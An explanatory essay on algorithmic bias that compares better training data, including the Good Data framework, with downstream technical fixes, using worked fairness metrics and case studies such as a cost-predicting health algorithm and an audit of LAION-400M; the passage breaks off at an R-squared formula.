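# Good Data and algorithmic bias: better training data compared with downstream technical fixes

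## What is algorithmic bias, and where can it be treated?

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some social groups worse than others in its errors, decisions or portrayals. Most of these systems are machine-learning models. A developer collects examples, known as training data, and a program adjusts a mathematical model until it reproduces the patterns in them. Employers use such models to sort applicants, lenders to judge creditworthiness, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

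Researchers disagree about where algorithmic bias comes from. In 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The philosopher Catherine Stinson recounts the exchange in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) and disputes LeCun's diagnosis, arguing that bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it. If LeCun is right, better data looks like the obvious remedy, though how far that follows depends on what "bias" and "biased data" mean.

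### Errors, decisions and portrayals

In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define the term neutrally as systematic deviation from some norm. It is useful to ask which norm is meant, because a model can match past records perfectly and still be unjust. Morally troubling deviations take one of three forms.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy, includes three kinds of harm that biased systems can cause. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system makes more mistakes about one group, as when face-analysis software works worst on women with dark skin. Allocative harms occur when a system distributes opportunities unequally. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites an experiment by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening otherwise identical CVs disadvantaged names associated with Black people and with women. Representational harms occur when a system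 portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, even if it makes no decisions about anyone. The taxonomy notes that these harms often occur together. They still need separate measurements because counting wrong answers does not detect stereotypes.

### One hiring model, from task to use

Suppose a firm wants software that reads job applications and picks people to interview. This program is a classifier because it sorts cases into classes, here "interview" and "reject".

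The firm must first say what the program should predict. No database has a column for "good employee", so somebody substitutes sales figures, performance reviews or length of service. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, read the websites of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments and found that vendors generally left this choice to the client. The choice can introduce bias. If women leave a firm early because managers treat them badly, a model that predicts length of service will score women lower, however carefully its builders work.

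The next stage is data collection. Eight of those 18 vendors built assessments from records of the client's past and current employees. These records leave out the applicants the firm rejected, and nobody knows how they would have performed. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms that choose interviewees, describes three ways to handle this gap: developers can train only on people who were interviewed, predict the recruiter's decision instead of the applicant's quality, or record everyone who wasn't interviewed as a poor candidate. The last two build the recruiters' past habits into the answers the model is trained to reproduce.

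Labels are the answers a model is trained to predict. Raghavan and colleagues note that when labels come from supervisors' evaluations, they can reflect the supervisors' prejudice against minorities. The model then predicts the supervisors' opinions rather than the job performance the firm wanted to predict.

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so mistakes about a small group have little effect on it. The form of the model matters too, and Stinson has a good case against blaming data alone. In 2020 the UK cancelled its school-leaving exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The historical results covered every school, but the model tied each pupil's grade closely to the school's past results. No pupil could get an A* at a school where no one had ever earned one. Pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average,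 and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. The old results already reflected unequal schooling, but using them did not require capping an individual's grade.

Developers then test the model, and a test with too few examples from one group can hide failures on that group. In two standard collections of face images, darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures, so a program could fail on them and still score well overall. After testing, someone sets the threshold, the score above which an applicant gets an interview. Using the same threshold for everyone can lead to very different interview rates for two groups.

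In the final stage, people use the system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual search, automated matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer lists. The choices a firm makes at this stage then become next year's training data.

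### What "biased data" can mean

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help solve any of them. Three of those problems recur throughout the debate.

Representation bias arises when the data contains too few examples of some people or places. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photograph came from India or Pakistan. Even a random sample can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only 5% of the examples.

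Historical bias is present when data accurately describes a world that is itself unfair. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, and it penalised phrases such as "women's chess club", according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), a summary of a Reuters investigation. The CVs accurately recorded who had applied, so calling them biased requires a moral judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes that judgement in its definition, under which historical bias exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as gender or race, but in principle should not. Someone who thinks the observed differences between groups are legitimate will therefore find no historical bias in the same data.

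Label bias occurs when the recorded label is a less accurate proxy for the truth in one group than in another. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a kind of measurement bias. For example, courts and police forces want to predict crime, but their records show arrests. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests.

The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles, which she fixes by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same approach with a hiring model that underrates women, but it doesn't help because the same prejudiced assessors rated the new candidates. The example is hypothetical, but the logic is sound, because collecting more data doesn't correct a faulty measurement.

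### Three measures and one table

The table gives invented results for the hiring classifier. "Suitable" means that the applicant would in fact have done the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable, shortlisted | 40 | 18 |
| Suitable, rejected | 10 | 12 |
| Unsuitable, shortlisted | 10 | 7 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 40 | 63 |

In the definitions below, A is the group, Y is the truth (1 if suitable) and Ŷ is the decision (1 if shortlisted). The definitions follow *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), with slightly simpler notation.

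Demographic parity requires that every group receive the decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women)

The classifier shortlists 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a difference of 25 percentage points. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a group may have grounds for a discrimination case if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 50% of the men's.

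Equalised odds compares people who are alike in truth:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, this is the true-positive rate, which is 40/50 = 80% for men and 18/30 = 60% for women. When y = 0, it is the false-positive rate, which is 10/50 = 20% for men and 7/70 = 10% for women. So women are less likely than men to receive a positive prediction, whether or not they are suitable.

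The group gap is the difference in accuracy between the groups that the model serves best and worst:

max P(Ŷ = Y | A) − min P(Ŷ = Y | A)

The model is right about 80 men and 81 women, a gap of one point in the women's favour. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would judge the model fair, because its many correct rejections of women offset the suitable women it misses.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) stresses that audits often treat a measured difference as exact, even though much of it may be noise when groups are small. With only 30 suitable women in the table, the 20-point difference in true-positive rates would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

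### Why the criteria conflict

In the table, 50% of the men and 30% of the women are suitable. These shares are called base rates, and the difference between them makes it hard to achieve every kind of equality at once.

Suppose the firm repairs equalised odds by bringing the women's rates to the men's, 80% and 20%. It now shortlists 24 of the 30 suitable women and 14 of the 70 unsuitable ones, 38 in all, against 50 men. Demographic parity still fails, and so does the four-fifths test, at 76%. If the firm instead insists on 50 women, at least 20 of them must be unsuitable, because only 30 suitable women applied. That puts the women's false-positive rate at 29% or more, and equalised odds fails. The algebra is short. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate and TPR and FPR are its true- and false-positive rates. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR,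 their selection rates differ by

(TPR − FPR) × (p_men − p_women) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 points

This is zero only if the base rates match or the classifier is useless because it picks suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate.

A further demand is that a place on the shortlist should mean the same for everyone. After the repair, 40 of 50 shortlisted men are suitable (80%) but only 24 of 38 women (63%). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the identity behind this, with PPV for the share of selected people who are truly positive:

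FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are both 80% for each group, the false-positive rate is 20% for men and 8.6% for women. In the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, the two sides focused on different parts of this equation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) then proved that when base rates differ, a score cannot meet both standards of fairness unless it predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to show that no finite checklist of criteria can certify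 a model as fair while the groups' data differ.

If assessors have underrated women, the 30% is wrong, and accurate labels would resolve the conflict by bringing the base rates together. If the difference is real, accurate data will still show it, and someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

### Three kinds of remedy

The firm could collect new data by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and recording how they do, or by having new assessors rate work samples without names. This is sourcing and curation, which means deciding whom the data comes from, who collects it and on what terms, then selecting, labelling and documenting it before training. Data adjustment is cheaper. The firm keeps its existing records but counts each successful woman twice, or drops some of the men. A downstream fix changes the training objective, the trained model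 or its outputs without changing the dataset, for instance by penalising unequal error rates during training or moving a threshold afterwards.

The research literature doesn't usually classify fixes by whether they collect new data or adjust existing data. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) divides technical fixes into those applied before, during and after training, and gives reweighting and resampling as examples of the first kind. Tan and colleagues have a "data-centric" category, a label that papers often use for both new collection and the adjustment of old data. All five methods in their category augment or resample existing data, for example by altering pictures or changing how often the model sees them. None involves photographing new people. A result about resampling is therefore little evidence for or against new collection.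 Showing a model the same 30 women twice gives it no information about the women missing from the data, so a failure of resampling is no evidence that adding those women would fail too.

### Three claims

People who call for better data may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One view is that data causes bias. Smola and Smola argue for a version of this view in which unfairness originates in the data because, if two groups' data were identical, any algorithm that ignored group membership would satisfy every fairness criterion.

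Another claim is that changing the data works better than changing the model. This does not follow from the claim about causes, because a bias that comes from the data might still be better corrected in the model. Smola and Smola themselves show that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group from the features a model uses, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that predicts the outcome. We can only tell which remedy works better by comparing them on the same task.

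The last claim, about rights and power, is that the people whom data describes should govern it. This is an important concern in Good Data, the framework of Angela Daly, S. Kate Devitt and Monique Mann. A company could ignore this principle and still close the gap in its system's performance between groups by scraping a balanced set of faces without asking anyone. Community control also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a community might have too few records to train an accurate model.

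## What does the Good Data framework ask for?

Good Data is a set of ideas about who should control data, what they should use it for, and when nobody should collect it. Angela Daly, S. Kate Devitt and Monique Mann began the project in late 2017, when they all worked at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. In *Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2019) explain that they had spent years criticising "bad data" practices, such as secretive mass collection and discriminatory automated decisions, without offering an alternative. They held a workshop for academics, activists and data practitioners, then put out an open call for chapters.

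The resulting book has twenty chapters, on subjects from genetic databases to smart homes. *Principles of ‘Good Data’*, a blog post by Devitt, Mann and Daly published shortly before the book's release, drew fifteen "preliminary" principles from its chapters. A conference paper, *Principles of Good Data* (Devitt, Mann and Daly, 2019), grouped the fifteen under four headings, which became the four pillars of *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (Daly, Devitt and Mann, 2021). The table matches principles to pillars based on the wording of the 2021 chapter.

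| Pillar | Principles behind it |
|---|---|
| Community | The people whom data describes direct its collection and use; communities share data and govern it together; people have access to their own data |
| Rights | Collectors respect human rights and the natural world |
| Usability | Data is fit for its purpose; collection is consensual, fair and transparent; measures of fairness are explicit; technology respects relationships between people; data is published and revisable where appropriate |
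| Politics | People use data to challenge the political and economic order; citizens lead data projects; open data supports activism; encryption and anonymity protect democracy; activists work with data that is "good enough" |

The remaining principle, that users must understand and control their personal data, fits under both community and rights. By 2021 the authors were less confident about this principle, writing that big data and AI may make it impossible for individuals to control everything they share.

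Daly and colleagues wrote the 2021 chapter in response to the lists of AI ethics principles that companies and governments were publishing. Most of those lists cover similar values, such as fairness, accountability and privacy, and most have no legal force. Daly and colleagues argue that a system could meet every principle while the organisation running it behaves unethically. Applying the pillars to a training set takes some interpretation, because they were not written as instructions for engineers, but several chapters of the 2019 book are concrete enough to help.

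### Community: who decides what to collect

Under the community pillar, someone building a training set from hospital records would involve the patients' communities in deciding what to record, and would consult them again before using the records for a new purpose.

Raymond Lovett and colleagues, Indigenous scholars from Australia, New Zealand and North America, give the book's fullest account of such control. They describe Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to decide what data anyone develops about their people, lands, ways of life and natural resources, and to control how that data is collected, owned and used. They connect this right to the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which Indigenous peoples may take part in decisions that affect them through representatives they choose.

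One of their cases shows how consent can fail. In the 1990s, a researcher at Arizona State University took DNA samples from more than 400 members of the Havasupai Tribe, who had agreed to a study of diabetes. The study found no genetic link, and the researcher later directed further analyses of the samples to study schizophrenia. The tribe sued and the parties settled, but the tribe's ban on genetics research was still in place when the book came out. Developers do something similar when they train a model on records that people provided for another reason.

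In 1995 First Nations in Canada made control of the data a condition of a government health survey in their communities. Their model is called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Federal agencies have accepted it to some degree, but Lovett and colleagues note that people mainly apply it to collecting new data, not to analysing existing censuses and surveys. This seriously limits its use for AI, because many developers work with existing data.

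Removing names from records doesn't resolve who should govern their use, either. New Zealand's government links de-identified records from more than 50 surveys and administrative datasets in one research database. Lovett and colleagues argue that legal ideas about individual privacy and ownership don't apply well to data on this scale. A model trained on anonymous Māori records could still produce conclusions about Māori as a people, and Māori advocates want to govern such uses collectively.

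Communities may also know better than outsiders what a dataset should record. Mayi Kuwayu, a study of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander wellbeing, used 24 focus groups to find out. But the case for data sovereignty doesn't depend on its effect on bias. If a people has a right to govern its data, it has that right even when the resulting model is less accurate.

### Rights: consent and the cost of collection

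The rights pillar covers people, animals, plants and the environment. A developer following it would obtain consent, collect only the data the task needs, and take into account the energy that storage and computing use.

In their "Good Data Manifesto", written for the book, Australian data practitioners Claire Trenham and Adam Steer make this more specific by asking whether data was collected for the purpose at hand or is a by-product of something else, and whether the people in it could realistically have opted out. Text scraped from websites would usually fail both tests, because its writers posted it for other reasons and few had a practical way to refuse. They also want services to discard personal data after use unless the person chooses otherwise.

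Daly and colleagues concede that an individual's preferences may conflict with the community's. A tribal ban on genetics research, for example, may frustrate a member who wants to take part. The framework has no rule for deciding who should prevail.

### Usability: data that suits its purpose

Trenham and Steer offer the questions most useful to a developer here. They want every dataset to come with a description of who paid for it, who collected it and why, how it has been processed, and how uncertain it is. It should also have a clear licence and a version number, so that users can correct or retire it. In the hiring example, such a description would show that the firm's records leave out everyone it rejected. This would warn the next person who trained a model on the records, though it wouldn't remove the bias.

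Many public data providers already follow the FAIR standard, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Trenham and Steer would add "ethical" and "revisable", because a dataset can meet the FAIR standard and still be objectionable. For example, records of wartime experiments on people could be well documented and openly published.

Under the usability pillar, people should also be explicit about what they mean by fairness. Daniel McNamara and colleagues show what this involves in a chapter on predicting whether people convicted of domestic violence offences in New South Wales will commit another within two years. An earlier model by Robin Fitzgerald and Timothy Graham predicted that 29.4% of Indigenous offenders would reoffend, but only 13.7% did. It predicted that 2.3% of non-Indigenous offenders would reoffend, but 6.1% did.

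McNamara and colleagues used 14,776 records from the same source, half for training and half for testing. Their first model closely matched each group's overall reoffending rate. But among people who did not reoffend, it rated Indigenous people as more than twice as risky as others. Deleting the column for Indigenous status reduced the difference but didn't remove it, because the other columns contained much of the same information.

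They then trained two neural networks against each other. One altered the records, and the other predicted from the altered records who was Indigenous. The first learned to make these predictions fail while keeping the records as close as possible to the originals. A setting called λ determined the balance between these two goals. The table shows the average risk that a standard statistical model assigned to each group, before the changes and after them with λ set to 10.

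| | Original: Indigenous | Original: non-Indigenous | Altered: Indigenous | Altered: non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 14.3% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Reoffended | 18.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between the groups almost vanished, but the model also became worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not. Among Indigenous people, the average gap in scores between these two groups fell from 4 points on the original data to 1.6 on the altered data. The chance that the model would rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 71% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The average risk assigned to people who reoffended fell by about a quarter, which is bad for potential victims. McNamara and colleagues point out that the potential victims of Indigenous offenders are more likely to be Indigenous.

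No choice of λ avoids this trade-off. The two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ (14.6% and 6.5%). By the same algebra as in the hiring example, a model can therefore equalise the groups' average scores among reoffenders, among non-reoffenders and overall only if it gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders the same average score. Label bias may also affect the recorded rates. McNamara and colleagues don't recommend a value for λ. They regard the choice as social and political, and their method shows its consequences.

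The experiment tested the effect of altering existing records in one dataset. It provides little evidence about community control, because the state still holds the records and decides how to use them.

### Politics: data as a means of pressure

Under the politics pillar, citizens should be able to use data to hold powerful institutions to account. A developer would have to ask who gains power from the finished model and make sure the people it affects can understand it.

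Activists rarely have the resources of a government or a large company, so Good Data accepts that they should work with "good enough data". Miren Gutiérrez develops this idea in a chapter on Syrian Archive, an organisation founded by human rights activists in 2014 to preserve videos of the Syrian war. Its staff save each video, check the uploader's record, match landmarks to satellite images and compare the footage with other evidence. They don't require their sources to be neutral, because they judge the video's content, not the source's motive. For a report on the bombing of Aleppo in 2016, they verified 1,748 videos and found evidence not cited by United Nations investigators, who had relied on interviews after the events.

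Gutiérrez concludes that whether data is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. For example, a few videos may prove that an aircraft bombed a hospital, but the whole archive could be a poor training set for a model that estimates where attacks happen, because videos come only from places where somebody could film and upload them.

### What the authors say about bias

Daly and colleagues accept that the quality of an AI system's output depends on its data. But they trace bias to unequal power in society, so they do not think better datasets or better code will be enough to solve it. In the 2019 book they write that building values into technology matters but is not sufficient. Their 2021 chapter endorses Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum's 2018 argument that trying to solve unfairness through code obscures the structural problems at the root of biased machine learning. Powles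 and Nissenbaum also object that the focus on bias hides the more basic question of whether anyone should use the system at all.

Daly and colleagues would ask that question before anyone introduced a system. The answer might be that nobody should collect the data, that certain organisations should not hold it, or that the task should not involve AI. Their questions about whether to collect data, and who should collect it, come partly from the Indigenous data sovereignty movement.

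The Good Data framework differs from the engineering claim that balanced data yields fair models. That claim is a prediction that the gap between groups will shrink when the training data represents every group well. Researchers can test it, and some have measured how much of a model's bias its data explains. Daly and colleagues make no such prediction. They could still object to the police having a face-recognition system that worked equally well on everyone, even though such a system would solve the engineer's problem.

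### Does fixing bias distract from harder questions?

Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued publicly after LeCun attributed the whitened image of Barack Obama to biased data. Gebru, a computer scientist, had shown with Joy Buolamwini that facial recognition was particularly inaccurate for Black women. According to *Power, Harms, and Data* (Loukides, 2020), Gebru rejected LeCun's account because it treated a problem of harm and power as a problem of statistics.

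Loukides sides with Gebru but accepts LeCun's technical point about the training photographs. He asks why the training set lacked the images it needed, and he blames development teams that are mostly white and male. A more varied team would plausibly have tested for this failure, but Loukides offers no evidence that such teams build less biased systems.

His case is stronger for systems that would be harmful even without bias. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, in which a payday lender uses an algorithm to set interest rates. The rates might meet some mathematical standard of fairness, but Loukides thinks the result cannot be fair because the industry exists to exploit vulnerable people on low incomes. He also points out that people blur faces in photographs to protect identities, and that PULSE, the tool in the Obama case, would undo this protection even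 if its makers trained it properly. That example is weaker than it looks, because PULSE invents the missing detail and cannot reliably recover the real face. The argument works better for face recognition, where greater accuracy for a minority also makes its members easier to track.

LeCun could be right about why the software failed, and Gebru could be right that correcting it would leave the more important questions unanswered. A developer can both improve a training set and ask whether the product should exist.

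In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses, of Delft University of Technology, worry that governments will address discrimination only by correcting datasets. They reviewed European Union policy documents on AI and found that these favoured "debiasing" datasets as the main answer. Some wrongly suggested that a corrected dataset guarantees a fair system. Bias can still enter through the model, and a developer may later fine-tune that model or apply it to a different task. European Digital Rights, a civil-society organisation, commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its position.

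Balayn and Gürses are just as critical of corrections to algorithms. They argue that both kinds of debiasing reduce discrimination to statistics and let technology companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. Both may also require companies to collect sensitive data, and Balayn and Gürses warn against increasing surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing. This is awkward for anyone who wants balanced datasets, since balance often means gathering more data about the people already most exposed.

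They would keep debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it. They also want every test for discrimination to include an assessment of the system's purpose, and they want the people affected to be able to demand audits and seek bans. Their report doesn't support the view that data work is better than downstream fixes, because its main objections apply to both.

The policy documents are reasonable evidence that a focus on bias can narrow a debate, but they don't show that it must. A finding of bias can also lead a company to give up on a system, as when Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool after it turned out to discriminate against women.

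### Objections to the framework

Good Data has no measure of success. An auditor could check whether a dataset has a licence, or whether a community agreed to its collection, but the pillars include no threshold for each quality and no rule for weighing a gain in one against a loss in another. Trenham and Steer acknowledge that their questions call for qualitative judgement and that some good datasets cannot satisfy all of them. Daly and colleagues avoid a universal score on principle. They assume that some moral facts may be objective while others are relative, so people have to judge each case and consult those who usually go unheard. This position is defensible in ethics, but it means that researchers cannot test whether Good Data reduces bias until someone chooses a measure, as McNamara and colleagues did.

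The principles can also conflict, most obviously those of openness and control. Devitt and colleagues admit that governments and companies can misuse open data to protect their own power. They answer that data should be open unless there are ethical reasons to withhold it, and they expect the right choice in each context to be "fairly obvious".

What the framework asks for isn't always obvious, even to contributors to the same book. Suppose public money pays for a health survey of a First Nations community. Trenham and Steer think publicly funded research data should be open, with exceptions for privacy and ethics, and that researchers should publish anonymous totals where possible. Under OCAP, the community would decide, and it might refuse to release even the totals because they describe the community as a whole. An exception for individual privacy cannot resolve this conflict. The community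 pillar suggests that the community should have the last word, but the framework does not rank its pillars.

Many people will reject the framework's politics pillar because Daly and colleagues want to dismantle existing power structures and suggest that the best outcome may require replacing neoliberal capitalism. They reply that AI is political anyway, because it is mostly the wealthy who design, fund and deploy it, and that ethics codes which ignore this help to preserve the existing order. That may be true, but it doesn't establish that their own programme is right. Much of the framework doesn't depend on that programme. A person can support consent, good documentation and Indigenous control of Indigenous data without opposing capitalism, and Daly and colleagues themselves welcome smaller steps by companies, such as better labour standards in supply chains.

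Daly and colleagues themselves raise perhaps the most damaging practical problem, that communities lack the means to build AI. In 2021 they wrote that a community would need storage, software, data scientists and access to large datasets, and that start-ups, corporations and governments dominated production for this reason. Charities already struggle to do their main work on tight budgets. Daly and colleagues say that current social and economic structures could not deliver AI that meets their standards, and that doing so would take massive investment at the very least.

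A community can influence a model without building one. The First Nations that set conditions on Canada's health survey gained control over data that a government wanted, and a community could set similar terms for a company that wants its language recordings or medical images. This works only if the company needs the community's cooperation, which it may not if it can scrape the data or buy it elsewhere. The community would also still rely on outside experts to run the system, which the usability pillar treats as a threat to sovereignty.

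## How much of a model's bias comes from its training data?

Apart from having too few examples of some groups, training data can bias a model in two main ways. The first is through association. If most photographs captioned "sailor" show men, a model trained on them will link sailors with men. The second is through labels that are poor proxies for what they are meant to measure.

Researchers can expose a bad label only if they have an independent measure of what the developer wanted to predict. Tracing an association to its source also requires knowing what is in the training data. Until recently, nobody had a full account of what was in the enormous web collections used to train modern image models.

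### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets a place. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

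Cost is a sensible stand-in for need because sicker people usually receive more care, and the product predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the medical records of the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnosis counts can mislead, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, but Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and laboratory results than white patients with the same score.

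The reason is that hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underrate Black patients' needs, and making it more accurate won't help. Standard validation won't reveal the problem because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, it tests whether a model predicts its label without checking that the label measures what matters.

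The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

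| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer could have defended any of the three labels as reasonable.

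The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national dataset. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The new label included health, which the test also measured, so some improvement was likely. The result is still strong evidence that the cost label contributed to the bias, because the patients, inputs and training process stayed the same.

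Doctors did little to correct the scores. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and the difference could easily be chance. Elsewhere, people's decisions have added bias that no change to the training data would have prevented. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who were more likely to override recommendations to grant bail when the defendant was Black.

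A bad label is not obviously a fault in the data, because the cost records were accurate and the hospital already held the diagnoses. The developer chose the wrong thing to predict. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats a dataset as part of how developers formulate a problem, which fits this case better than the slogan "bias in, bias out". Labelling is part of curation, so changing the label was a data remedy, although it required no new patients or measurements.

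### Labelling 200 million pictures of people

Associations are harder to trace than labels because they build up over millions of examples. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images and their captions. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. Researchers often blamed such collections for the stereotypes in image models, but they had labelled the people in only parts of them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the entire collection.

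Girrbach and colleagues started with the 376 million images they had managed to download and ran a program that draws a box around each person. It drew about 277 million boxes. In 200 images checked by hand, the boxes were right in 82.5%. In 10%, a box surrounded something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the program missed someone. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which are too small for anyone to judge gender reliably. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.

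There were too many people to label by hand, so three AI models that can interpret images each classified a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes to which all three models gave the same label, though for some of the "mixed" ones they accepted two matching labels out of three. They trained a smaller classifier on most of these and ran it on every box. They built a classifier for race and ethnicity in much the same way, from a sample of 7 million images, with the categories Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian, white and "unclear". All these labels describe how a person looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies.

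Two people then labelled 648 images to check the classifiers. The people and the gender classifier never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the people chose "unclear". Race was harder to label. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people and the classifier scored 0.638, only slightly below the 0.654 between the two people. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a second person's judgement, which isn't very reliable for race. Disagreement was high over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

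Men appeared in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appeared in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes gave no clear sign of race.

Girrbach and colleagues next searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist", and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole collection. Men appeared 57% more often than expected from their share of the collection. People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Captions for Middle Eastern people were also the most negative. Among captions that weren't neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men in general and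 21% for women.

These figures don't show that the captions describe anyone as a criminal, because the word list includes "homicide", "prosecution" and "acquittal", which might appear in captions about victims, lawyers or innocent defendants. The figure for Middle Eastern people also depends on one of the labels people agreed on least. If the classifier relied on the setting of a photograph as well as the face, it may have wrongly labelled some people in war zones as Middle Eastern. Such errors matter most for small groups, because a modest number of them can change a small group's figures a lot.

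### How well does the data predict the model?

In the audit's most important experiment, Girrbach and colleagues tested whether the gender imbalance in the data predicts the gender bias in models trained on it. They used 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each category, they found the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They measured data bias as the share of these images that showed women.

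CLIP turns texts and images into lists of numbers and compares them, so its bias is a matter of distance. The researchers calculated

model bias = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

A positive result for "nurse" means that CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. The researchers then plotted model bias against data bias, with one point for each category, and fitted a straight line. They reported how well it fitted using R-squared:

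R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared errors around the average)

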